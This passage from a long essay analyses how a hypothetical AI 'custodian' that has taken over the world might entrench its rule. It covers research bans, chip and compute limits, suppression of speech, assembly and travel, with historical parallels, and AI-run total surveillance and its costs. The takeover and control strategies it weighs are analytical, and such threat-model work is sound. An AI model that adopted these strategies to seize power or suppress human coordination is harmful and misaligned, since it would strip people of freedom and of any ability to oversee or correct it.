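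Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but expect it to do negligible damage outside AI, and they point to American precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out alone. A 1951 law lets officials forbid inventors from publishing or even using their own inventions. In 1979 the government went to court over an article on the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive*, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates free speech. These laws did not make the United States a closed society, but few people need bomb physics in their work. AI training relies on the same calculus, algebra and statistics that engineers and economists use every day. A custodian could permit all of that and forbid only its use in AI, but every mathematics teacher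 would then need to know which uses were forbidden.

The number of people a custodian would need to watch depends on how much skill it would take to build a rival. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies, perhaps a few hundred of them critical, and about 70,000 people who attend the main conferences. Millions more, possibly tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge. The treaty's suggested measures include interviewing former AI researchers, tracking their jobs and placing auditors in some of the organisations that employ them. For those people, life under a custodian might resemble permanent parole, while their neighbours lived much as before. A gentler precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. A custodian could also wait for the knowledge to die out. If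 nobody taught the subject, everyone who had trained a large model would be dead within about a century, and the remaining danger would be that someone might rediscover the methods.

A slow computer can finish a large job if nobody interrupts it. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Frequent inspections can therefore replace some of the limits on hardware. If a custodian inspected every workshop monthly and could always recognise a training run in progress, it could allow clusters of nearly 400 chips with the same protection, because even those would need a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. People would have much better computers but would have to accept the monthly inspections.

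### Whether controlling chips would be enough

If a rival AI will always need a large data centre, a custodian can protect itself while restricting human freedom very little. It could close the AI chip factories and collect the chips already in use. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million of these chips by late 2025. People could still travel freely and publish anything, including physics research, because no idea would be dangerous without the machines to run it on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the industry behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which is far too long for a secret project to escape a watchful custodian's notice.

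Human governments have found chips hard to contain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI compute. However, export controls had to work alongside a booming legal trade. A custodian that had stopped production would only have to deal with chips that already existed.

The argument against relying on chip controls is that algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so the largest cluster a ruler can safely leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. If this continued, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". They doubt that anyone could monitor so many machines and think it would be wrong to try, which is partly why they propose the research ban.

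A custodian would face the same choice. It could leave home computers alone if it completely stopped people from finding and spreading better algorithms, or it could leave research alone if it took away all the computers. Controlling knowledge is more intrusive, because the control is hard to confine to laboratories. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, by itself reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress would. Such an idea can fit in a short paper. A custodian that feared such ideas would have to control journals first, then courses, and finally conversations between people who understood the subject.

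### How quickly a safe limit could shrink

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability is falling differ widely. The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. Ho, who led that study, now guesses that the rate is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and gets between 16-fold and 60-fold, depending on the averaging method. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

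The price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, better algorithms account for about a threefold fall each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this figure alongside two similar ones.

Other evidence suggests that progress is much slower on small machines. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed recent improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. Adding estimates from other research, they could account for a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scales between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain overall. Most of that larger gain seems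 to come from a few changes, above all the transformer, that help more as the training run gets bigger.

Suppose a custodian starts with the treaty's limit of 16 H100s, which can perform about 16 quadrillion operations per second. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the limit must fall to 16/gᵗ H100s after t years. The table gives this limit in operations per second, with rough comparisons to familiar devices.

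| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after 10 years | Limit after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 270 trillion (a top gaming graphics card) | 5 trillion (a recent smartphone) |
| 2-fold | 15 trillion (a games console) | 15 billion (a desktop from the mid-2000s) |
| 3-fold | 270 billion (a smartphone from the mid-2010s) | 4.5 million (a desktop from the early 1990s) |
| 10-fold | 1.6 million (a desktop from about 1990) | One operation every 1.8 hours |

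The limit would fall below the level of a recent smartphone in about eight years at the threefold rate, or in less than four at the tenfold rate.

The last figure in the table is absurd, since a child with a pencil can do arithmetic faster than that. The trend must stop before that point, and the threefold row probably breaks down too. Two years of computing at that row's twenty-year limit is about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, roughly enough to train the smallest models in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. There is no reason to think such a model could be a threat. As the limit shrinks, it also enters the range where they found that progress had been slow.

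A ban would also weaken the trend because the companies that produced it had enormous budgets and could test ideas on large clusters. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some of the best ideas look unimpressive on small machines, so people with only small machines might never recognise them. If AIs had done most of the research before the takeover, people might not even know the best existing methods.

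None of this guarantees that a custodian could prevent a rival AI. Ho notes that the small-scale study extends its results across five orders of magnitude of compute, and that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. A very different approach to AI could also break the trend suddenly. The human brain learns from far less data than current models and runs on about 20 watts, so a machine could in principle do the same. Scher and colleagues worry that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might find such an approach. A custodian could therefore rely on controlling chips for several years, and probably longer if it also stopped large-scale research, but not for the billions of years it might expect to rule.

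Cheaper hardware is a simpler problem. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. On that trend, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $31,000 after ten years and $2,000 after twenty. But those gains come from factories, which a custodian could close or run itself.

### A small rival against an old custodian

These estimates describe the compute needed for a fixed level of ability, but a custodian would keep improving. If somebody used a home computer twenty years later to train an AI as capable as the custodian was when it took over, that AI would face a ruler with a twenty-year lead, whereas the custodian had only human institutions to overcome. Even if the custodian had only the AI chips that existed in late 2025, it would have about a million times as many as a rival with 16. The custodian could probably also use any better algorithm that people discovered,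 if it hadn't already found the algorithm itself.

The custodian might be vulnerable in its early years, but training a rival would still take a large cluster, which is easy to find. By the time a small computer could do it, the custodian should be much harder to hurt. It would therefore need to control knowledge strictly only if algorithms improved faster than its own defences.

Models that people already have are an important exception. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. If that were still true at the time of a takeover, hobbyists might own AIs only slightly less capable than the first ones able to seize power, and could run them without further training. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall public models, and warn that once a model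 is dangerous to run, controls on training are no longer enough and governments would need more invasive ones. A young custodian might respond by collecting graphics cards and searching people's stored files, even if it had no interest in what they said to each other.

A weak rival could also do damage without winning. Scher and colleagues argue that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour the attacker so strongly that defence is impractical. A disease could kill the people the custodian wanted to keep, even though it would not harm the custodian's machines, and a rival might be able to bargain just by threatening to release one. Better medicine and early detection would reduce this danger, but it would not disappear as the custodian got stronger.

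An old custodian might keep the research ban anyway if it placed no value on human science, however small the danger had become.

### Life without general-purpose computers or open science

A general-purpose computer runs any program its owner can write. A custodian could replace such computers with devices that run only approved software, much as many phones already accept only approved operating systems, or it could let people send their programs to the custodian's own machines for checking. Many people would hardly notice, because they could still write letters, watch films and look up the weather. The change would mainly affect people who write programs and anyone who wanted to calculate something the custodian disliked. It would also reduce privacy, because nobody could trust a device to keep a message secret from the custodian that designed it.

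If the limit fell to the level of an early-1990s desktop, the change would be much more obvious. People lived full lives with computers like that, and with none at all, but weather forecasting, genetic research and much of modern engineering now depend on far more powerful machines. A custodian could do this work itself and give farmers their forecasts and patients their treatments, but human experts could not independently check either.

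Open science would be harder to replace, because its value lies partly in people finding things out for themselves and correcting each other in public. A ban on AI research could also spread to related fields. The MIRI treaty leaves open the possibility of restricting brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells, if such work seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A custodian that reasoned the same way might stop people from studying their own brains in detail. It could still give them a cure for dementia, but it might never let them learn how the cure worked.

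The treaty also asks countries to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries. A student who stumbled on a more efficient way for machines to learn would have to report it and then keep quiet, perhaps for life. The custodian could not publish an exact list of forbidden ideas without spreading them, so careful researchers would avoid whole areas that were probably harmless. Without AI research of their own, people could not work out whether a rival was still possible, so they would have only the custodian's word that the restrictions were still necessary.

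## Stopping organised resistance: limits on speech, assembly and travel

People who did not trust the custodian's word might organise against it. Human rulers face the same danger, and many tolerate a lot of complaint but break up meetings, close newspapers and control who may travel, because they worry more about unhappy subjects acting together than about unhappiness itself. Whether a custodian would do the same depends partly on whether a crowd could hurt it, since a crowd can't win over machines as it can a king's soldiers.

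### From private grievance to joint action

Resistance usually develops in steps. Someone comes to resent the ruler, then learns that others do too. The resentment next has to become common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. A group can then agree on a plan that each member trusts the rest to carry out, and act on it. Limits on speech, assembly and travel interfere with different steps.

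| Step | What it requires | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Private grievance | A reason to resent the ruler | Better treatment or propaganda |
| Learning that others share it | Honest talk, or news from elsewhere | Limits on speech and publishing |
| Common knowledge | Meetings, or news that everyone knows everyone has seen | Limits on assembly and mass media |
| A plan | Repeated private contact within a group | Bans on associations, limits on private messages |
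| Joint action | People in the right places at the right time | Limits on travel, curfews |

Instead of limiting speech, assembly and travel, a custodian could try to remove the grievances behind resistance. It could remove the material ones using very few resources, but some people would resent being ruled by a machine even if it met all their material needs.

A ruler also finds it hard to tell who is discontented. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, and 16 months later a revolution had driven him out. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led it, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. The economist Timur Kuran explains such surprises by people's habit of hiding what they think. In Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, people choose which side to support in public by weighing how others will treat them against the discomfort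 of pretending. Let x, between 0 and 1, be how far a person privately favours the opposition, and let S be the share of society that the person expects to side with it. The person joins the opposition when

A(S) + N(x) > G(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

where A and G are the rewards of having company on the opposition's side and the government's side, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. As S rises, the left-hand side grows and the right-hand side shrinks, so people who are undecided between the two have a tipping point. A ruler can keep them below it without changing anyone's private opinion, simply by making sure that they underestimate S.

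### How one missing link can stop a revolt

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) turns the idea of a tipping point into a model of crowds. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window but nobody follows, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

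If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people with thresholds of x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Small differences in F can matter enormously. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about four people riot. If it is 13, practically everyone does. A ruler who knew the average level of discontent exactly would still not know which of these to expect.

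Cutting communication can have the same effect as changing the people. Suppose ten people with thresholds from 0 to 9 live in two villages connected by one road, with the even numbers in the eastern village and the odd numbers in the western one. While news travels along the road, the person with threshold 0 starts the revolt in the east, the person with threshold 1 joins in the west, and people in each village keep joining in turn until all ten have revolted. If the ruler closes the road, only the person with threshold 0 revolts, even though the ruler has arrested nobody and changed nobody's mind. The next boldest person in the east needs two companions and can see only one, while nobody in the west hears about the revolt.

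The effect of closing the road depends on who lives where. If the five boldest people all lived in the east, five people would still revolt. A ruler who can't observe thresholds doesn't know which link matters, and so has a reason to cut many.

### Why a meeting is more dangerous than a message

Granovetter's rioters watch each other but make no plans. If all 100 people in the second crowd could meet beforehand and trust what they heard, they could agree to start together, and enough people would be rioting to meet each person's threshold. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe 1999) argues that simple threshold models exaggerate how fragile a revolt is because they assume that information flows only one way. Once people can answer each other, removing the boldest person may not stop the revolt.

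Chwe also shows why it matters who talks to whom. Four people will each revolt only if at least three take part, counting themselves. In one arrangement they form a square and each person talks only to the two next to them, so Ann never talks to Cara and Ben never talks to Dan. Ann knows that she, Ben and Dan are willing, which makes three. But Ben doesn't know whether Dan is willing, so his decision depends on Cara, and Ann doesn't know whether Cara is willing. If Cara were unwilling, Ben would know of only one possible partner and stay at home. Ann therefore can't rely on Ben. Everyone else is in the same position, so nobody revolts.

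If Ann, Ben and Cara all talk to each other and Dan talks only to Cara, there are still four links, but three people now share the same knowledge and know that they share it, so they revolt. A ruler could therefore prevent a revolt without reducing the amount of conversation, by stopping people from forming groups in which everyone talks to everyone else. But if the people in the square passed on what they heard, each would soon know about all the others, and all four would revolt. A ban on meetings therefore mainly delays a revolt, unless the ruler also slows or reads private messages.

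In Chwe's simulations, close friendships help a revolt more than looser acquaintances do when people will join with only a few others, but less when they need many others to take part. Travel restrictions mostly cut the looser ties, because close friends often live near each other. The restrictions should therefore be more effective against a mass uprising, which most people won't risk joining until many others have, than against a small conspiracy.

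### What Chinese censors remove and what they leave

Censorship of the Chinese internet is unusually direct evidence that a government can distinguish complaints from attempts to coordinate action. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, before censors could delete them, then checked repeatedly to see which had been removed. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, ranging from an online game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and analysed a random sample of about 127,000. Censors deleted about 13% of posts overall.

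Discussion tended to come in bursts, and the researchers traced 87 of these to particular events. Some involved collective action, which they defined as street protests and crowds, people with a record of organising them, and nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests before. During these bursts, the share of posts that censors deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. It was 1 point lower during bursts about government policy and 4 points lower during bursts about other news.

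Censors deleted about 80% of posts about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing in Fuzhou, whether the posts criticised or defended the government. They deleted only about 10% of posts on the one-child policy, corruption and rising food prices, even though some bitterly attacked officials. Some of the most heavily censored subjects weren't political. Censors removed posts about a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation, which sent people in one province rushing to buy it after the Fukushima nuclear accident. They also removed local messages of support for an environmental campaigner whom the central government backed, probably because he had organised people before. King and colleagues conclude that the Chinese people are "individually free but collectively in chains". The two exceptions they found were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves,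 which censors consistently deleted.

That study could not include posts that software held back before publication. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, avoided the problem by writing 1,200 posts themselves and submitting them to 100 sites in three rounds between April and July 2013. They randomly assigned the subjects and the political slant. Posts about four collective-action events were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other current events. Whether a post praised or attacked the government again made no measurable difference. Censors also left up posts about collective action that took place only online or outside mainland China, because their concern was with people gathering physically in places the government controlled.

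Other researchers dispute how general this pattern is. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts it with a rival view, that the Communist Party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, re-examine the 2013 findings in light of official consultations. How a government treats criticism it has invited is poor evidence of how it treats uninvited criticism. This objection applies less to the experiment, because its topics included a stock market crash and an investigation of a provincial vice-governor, on which a government is unlikely to consult the public. Neither the 2013 study nor the experiment measured arrests, threats or the posts people were too afraid to write, which King and colleagues expect are the most important things they missed.

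Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, used 13.2 billion microblog posts from 2009 to 2017 to measure communication between cities. They found that social media had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes despite strict censorship, and that it also spread unrest from one cause to another. Human censors took up to a day to find most of the posts they wanted to remove, which may be long enough for news to reach the next city. A custodian could probably read everything at once, so what got past the Chinese censors is a poor guide to what would get past a custodian.

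### The freedoms that autocrats ration

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005), in *Development and Democracy*, find a pattern similar to China's in about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999. They distinguish ordinary public goods, such as primary schools, buses and clinics, from "coordination goods", which help opponents organise but contribute relatively little to economic growth. The coordination goods are political rights such as free speech and peaceful assembly, other human rights including freedom to travel at home and abroad, a free press, and access to higher education.

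Autocrats supply ordinary public goods much more readily than political freedoms. Fidel Castro improved health care in Cuba and the North Korean government raised literacy above 95%, while both tightly restricted anything that could help an opposition. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, allowing a free press and civil liberties lowers an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20%, while supplying other public goods either makes no difference or helps it survive. The direction of causation is uncertain, because a government already losing power may have to allow newspapers it would rather close. Still, autocrats consistently withhold these freedoms, which suggests that they consider them dangerous.

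Bueno de Mesquita and Downs point out that coordination goods generally cost no more than other public goods, and that some cost more to suppress than to allow, since a government must pay for police, jamming equipment and propaganda. Governments that suppress them are therefore not doing it to save money. Coordination goods are the closest human parallel to a freedom that costs little to provide but carries a high security risk. Suppressing them while providing other public goods also fits the comfortable but restricted life that people might have under a custodian, with excellent hospitals and no independent newspapers.

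### Passes and forbidden meetings

In the spring of 1885, Métis led by Louis Riel and some Cree and Assiniboine fighters rose against the Canadian government on the prairies. Soldiers defeated them within months. Indian Department officials then required First Nations people to have a pass signed by the local Indian agent before leaving their reserves. Hayter Reed, a senior department official, proposed the pass system for bands that had taken part in the fighting, and Prime Minister John A. Macdonald agreed to extend it to those that had not. Parliament never passed a law authorising it, and Macdonald knew that officials could not legally punish anyone for leaving. Agents instead threatened to withhold rations and had people arrested for vagrancy or trespass. In some places the system lasted into the 1930s.

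Under the pass system, First Nations people needed an agent's signature to visit another reserve, so they could not easily hear its grievances, attend a large ceremony there or make plans with its leaders. A separate rule, which required prairie First Nations farmers to get a permit to sell their crops and cattle, had a more economic purpose. Officials said it protected the farmers from swindlers, and it also protected white settlers from competition. But agents soon also used the passes for purposes that had little to do with preventing an uprising, such as discouraging parents from visiting their children at residential schools.

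In the American South, owners had economic reasons to restrict movement, because they lost the value of years of labour when an enslaved person ran away. They also feared revolt from early on. In 1680, Virginia's legislature included a pass law in an act for preventing insurrections, and warned in the preamble about gatherings for feasts and burials. In August 1831, Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher who could read, led a revolt in Southampton County, Virginia. The rebels killed about 55 white people, and militias and mobs killed many Black people in return, including many who had taken no part.

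Several states tightened their laws. In 1832 Virginia prohibited Black people, enslaved or free, from preaching or holding religious meetings. The same year Alabama introduced fines of $250 to $500 for teaching any Black person to read or write. It also prohibited more than five enslaved men from meeting away from their plantation, even if their owners had given them passes. Owners could not waive this limit, which suggests that it was meant to prevent organised resistance rather than to protect their property. The ban on free Black preachers stopped respected people from addressing gatherings, where common knowledge forms, and did not protect anyone's supply of labour.

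No later slave revolt in the United States matched Turner's, but it is hard to say how much the new laws contributed, since armed white patrols would have made revolt extremely dangerous anyway. The discontent remained. When Union armies reached the South during the Civil War, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to them. About 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union, most of them formerly enslaved.

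### A ruler whose army can't defect

All these rulers needed people. In Kuran's model, power depends on everyone's public support, weighted by their influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for much more than a peasant in a remote region. Before the Russian Revolution of February 1917, many people believed that the army was loyal to the Tsar and that no revolution could succeed without the army's support. The crowds in Petrograd became decisive when the garrison joined them.

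A mature custodian's soldiers, police and factory workers are machines, so the weight of every human in Kuran's sum is close to zero. All ten villagers, or all of humanity, could revolt without changing who controls the power stations. A general strike would also be useless if the custodian did not depend on human labour. Granovetter's model predicts how many people will join a revolt, but not whether the revolt will have any effect.

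Large crowds might not form. People have thresholds for joining a riot partly because each rioter is less likely to be caught when there are more of them. With the AI police that Shulman imagines, a custodian could identify the thousandth rioter as easily as the first. Joining a crowd would no longer protect people from being caught, although it would still offer companionship and the satisfaction of being honest about their views. Most people would then stay at home even without a ban on assembly.

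A custodian might also have less reason than a human government to suppress bad news about itself, because its rule doesn't depend on people believing it is popular or invincible. If it had its own army, it would be just as strong after everyone admitted to hating it. By contrast, *Now out of Never*, in which Kuran extends the theory to the fall of communism, describes how East Europeans who hid their opposition made governments they despised seem invincible. Those governments fell in 1989 when they no longer seemed so.

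The comparison with human rulers works better for a young custodian that still needs human workers, who could strike, and perhaps human guards, who could change sides. Restrictions like China's would make sense for it. So would tolerating criticism that doesn't lead to action, as China does, since it would learn from complaints which of its human officials were causing trouble.

### How organised people could help a rival AI

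People can be dangerous to a ruler even if they can't defeat it alone. Enslaved people in the South had almost no chance of overthrowing slavery by themselves, but they became a serious military threat to the Confederacy once there was a Union army to join. Under a custodian, the equivalent of that army would be a rival AI, or another ruling AI that wanted human recruits. Organised people could build the rival, hide it, guard it or give it access to places the custodian did not watch.

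People could also get around limits on hardware by organising. If each household may own one powerful computer, a thousand households could try to train a model together, although ordinary internet connections would slow them down considerably. The custodian could respond by controlling how computers connect or by preventing large groups from organising in secret, and doing more of one would reduce the need for the other.

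A project to build a rival would probably involve a few skilled people who trusted each other rather than a crowd, because small groups are better at keeping secrets. If each member of a conspiracy has an independent 5% chance per year of giving it away, ten people have about a 60% chance of keeping their secret for a year, while 100 people have about a 0.6% chance. Such a small group would also have low thresholds in Granovetter's sense, meaning that its members will act even if very few others do. They already know each other's views, so censoring newspapers and banning demonstrations would do almost nothing to stop them.

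A custodian mainly worried about a rival would need different rules from a government that fears revolution. It could let a million people fill a square and denounce it. It would care more about unmonitored meetings between people with the skills to build a rival, and about journeys to places where someone might have hidden chips. These rules would restrict most people far less than the pass system, though they could restrict a small number of engineers more.

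Crowds would still pose some risk even then. Demonstrators could hide a small group's movements or damage a cable when it suited the group, and the group could recruit from a large movement. These dangers are indirect, and a custodian with capable police could deal with most of them without banning crowds.

### Why a strong custodian might still forbid meetings

Human autocrats risk harming their own economies when they repress people. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs describe how autocrats try to make political coordination harder without also hindering trade and investment, since a stagnant economy threatens them too. They can usually manage this, except perhaps in the richest economies. Slaveholders similarly needed enslaved people to carry goods, run errands and work for hire, so they could not keep everyone on the plantation.

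A mature custodian has no such reason to hold back. It faces less danger from people who organise than a human government does, but it also loses less than a government would by stopping them. Which difference matters more depends on whether it places any value on people being able to meet.

Restrictions can last much longer than the danger that led to them, as the Canadian pass system did. Within a few years of 1885, settlers and police on the prairies greatly outnumbered anyone likely to rebel, yet agents were still issuing passes half a century later. They continued partly from habit and partly because the passes had become useful for other purposes. Those reasons need not apply to an AI, but people under a custodian would have no more say in whether restrictions continued than the people restricted by the passes did.

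Organised people could also gain power over a custodian that wants them alive by threatening to withhold what it values, for instance by refusing food or refusing to have children. One person's refusal would hardly matter, but everyone's would defeat the purpose of keeping them, so the threat depends entirely on coordination. The custodian would lose at most whatever people are worth to it, perhaps a trillionth of its resources, but the same amount limits what it would give up for their freedom. It might ban mass organisations to prevent a mass refusal, or it might find ways to keep people alive and raise new ones without their consent.

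A capable custodian could at least draw its rules more precisely than human censors do. King and colleagues suggest that Chinese censors delete everything about a sensitive event partly because they cannot reliably judge which posts might lead to action, which is how a rumour about salt became one of the most heavily censored subjects. An AI that understood each conversation could ignore people who were only buying salt and concentrate on, for example, six engineers who wanted to spend a month in a remote cabin with no microphones.

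## Total surveillance, and whether watching could replace forbidding

A custodian could forbid the engineers' trip, or it could let them go and put microphones in the cabin. The engineers would then be free to travel and meet, but they would lose their privacy. If a custodian could watch everybody this closely, it might need very few bans, because it could wait to see who was doing something dangerous.

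### How a complete monitoring system would work

The best-known design is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where the philosopher Bostrom asked what governments would have to do if some discovery made mass destruction easy. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, threats of punishment would not be enough, because a few people would use the bomb even if they were sure they would be caught. Governments would have to intercept every attempt. A custodian that feared a rival AI would face a similar problem, since one small group might need to succeed only once.

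Bostrom calls the solution a "high-tech panopticon", after a prison design in which a guard can see into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions, and may take it off only in places with enough sensors of their own. AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects as the recordings arrive. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police arrest only the few who ignore repeated warnings. Encryption doesn't help anyone hide, because the cameras record what people type and what is on their screens.

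Bostrom calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output if its price fell to about $140 per person per year. He chose the tag's Orwellian name on purpose, and he presents the system as an example of what stability might require, not as a recommendation. He counts the protection as a considerable reason to strengthen surveillance, but offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, one of which is that surveillance could help despots.

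A custodian would probably use AI at every stage, because human officers might sympathise with the people they watched. It would also have no use for another of Bostrom's suggestions, showing an anonymised recording to 100 random citizens and alerting the authorities if at least ten find it suspicious. That might work against people who want to destroy cities, because nearly everyone would want to stop them, but many citizens would side with suspects who were trying to free humanity from the custodian.

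### From informers to machines

Human governments have never watched everyone, because watching takes too much labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, came unusually close. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the German agency that took over its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so roughly one person in 57 worked for the Stasi in some way. The same ratio worldwide would require 140 million people.

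Even a force of that size missed most of what people said. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Tegmark (2017) quotes Wolfgang Schmidt, a former Stasi lieutenant colonel, who complained that he had the technology to spy on only 40 phones at a time and had to drop one to add another. Listening to one person around the clock takes four people each working 42 hours a week, so no society could do it for everybody. The Stasi's files also did not prevent its collapse. Activists occupied its Erfurt office on 4 December 1989, and a crowd stormed its Berlin headquarters six weeks later.

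AI removes the shortage of listeners, and it is getting cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for $0.0004 per question.

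Suppose that judging whether a person is doing something dangerous takes about as much work as one of these exam questions, and that a monitor makes this judgement once a minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the price per person is

525,600 × $0.0004 ≈ $210 a year

or about $1.7 trillion for 8 billion people. That is half as much again as Bostrom's $140, and it doesn't include the cameras.

The price will probably keep falling, but nobody knows how fast. Roodman and Bye find that the decline for a given level of performance slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* cites separate estimates of 3.2-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another. After three more years, $210 would fall to about 10 cents at the 13-fold rate, $2 at the 4.7-fold rate and $6 at the 3.2-fold rate.

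The starting figure is crude because interpreting video is a different task from answering written questions. Also, a monitor that was wrong a quarter of the time, as these models are on the exam, would be useless for security. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that reliable work needs retries and checks as well as thought, so its price should fall more slowly.

A custodian would budget surveillance in machines rather than dollars. If it took over with the roughly 20 million AI chips that existed in late 2025, each chip would have to watch 400 people. Checking each person once a minute would take almost seven checks a second. A small model might manage that, but the custodian would have no chips left for anything else, so in its first years it would probably watch some people much more closely than others. Shulman's several AI police for every human would have to come later still.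 One of today's chips uses 1,000 watts, ten times as much power as a human body, so the police would be as cheap as Shulman expects only if hardware became far more efficient.

### Stopping people only at the last step

Bostrom notes that an AI police force would weaken a ruthless ruler's reasons for killing people, because the ruler could stay in power without doing so. By similar reasoning, a ruler who can always stop a dangerous act just before it happens has less need to ban the reading, meeting and travelling that might lead up to it. Several writers have imagined AIs that rule in this permissive way, usually as something humanity might build on purpose.

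According to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), Yudkowsky told an audience of five around 2001 that humanity should build a "Sysop", a superintelligence with absolute control that would enforce safety and prevent rogue AIs. The name is short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer. Users can run whatever programs they like, but the system blocks any program that tries to open somebody else's files. In his later essay *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky pictured a good superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, then fades into the background like the laws of nature. People would rarely notice such a ruler, although it would presumably have to know a great deal about what they did.

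In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed a more limited version. The AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide online and physical surveillance, and it would control a huge number of robots. Its builders would program it to give up power within 200 years and to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance.

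A custodian would have neither of these limits. It would share only the Nanny's instruction to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its other goals, which could cover almost anything. According to the reference article *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a safe AI Nanny would require solving most of the problems of making a fully friendly AI. If they are right, people could end up with a custodian by trying and failing to build a Nanny.

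Tegmark describes two AIs that are permissive to different degrees. One, the "benevolent dictator," divides the Earth into sectors for pursuits such as learning, art, parties, religion and wilderness, and people can travel between them at hypersonic speed. Rules within a sector can be strict, but anyone who breaks one may leave for good instead of accepting the punishment. The AI also bans some acts everywhere, such as harming people, making weapons and trying to create a rival superintelligence. Everyone wears a bracelet that can monitor, sedate or kill them.

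Tegmark's "gatekeeper" aims only to prevent another superintelligence, and interferes as little as it can. It begins by spreading ideas that make superintelligence unattractive. If researchers go ahead anyway, it tries to discourage or distract them, and as a last resort it sabotages their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of it. It allows a great deal of technology short of superintelligence. In Conn's (2017) summary, *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, robots only slightly less intelligent than humans are common.

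People in either of these worlds could talk, gather and travel far more freely than First Nations people could under the pass system. But the gatekeeper's methods are deeply intrusive even though it restricts little, because erasing a thought from someone's mind goes further than any censor has gone. Under the dictator, people who want more say over their society keep quiet even though the rules don't require it, because they believe that challenging the AI would be suicidal.

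### How long a custodian could afford to wait

A permissive custodian needs enough time to intervene between the first clearly dangerous act and the harm it would cause. Bostrom lists this time among the factors that determine whether surveillance succeeds, along with how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from behaviour nobody wants to ban.

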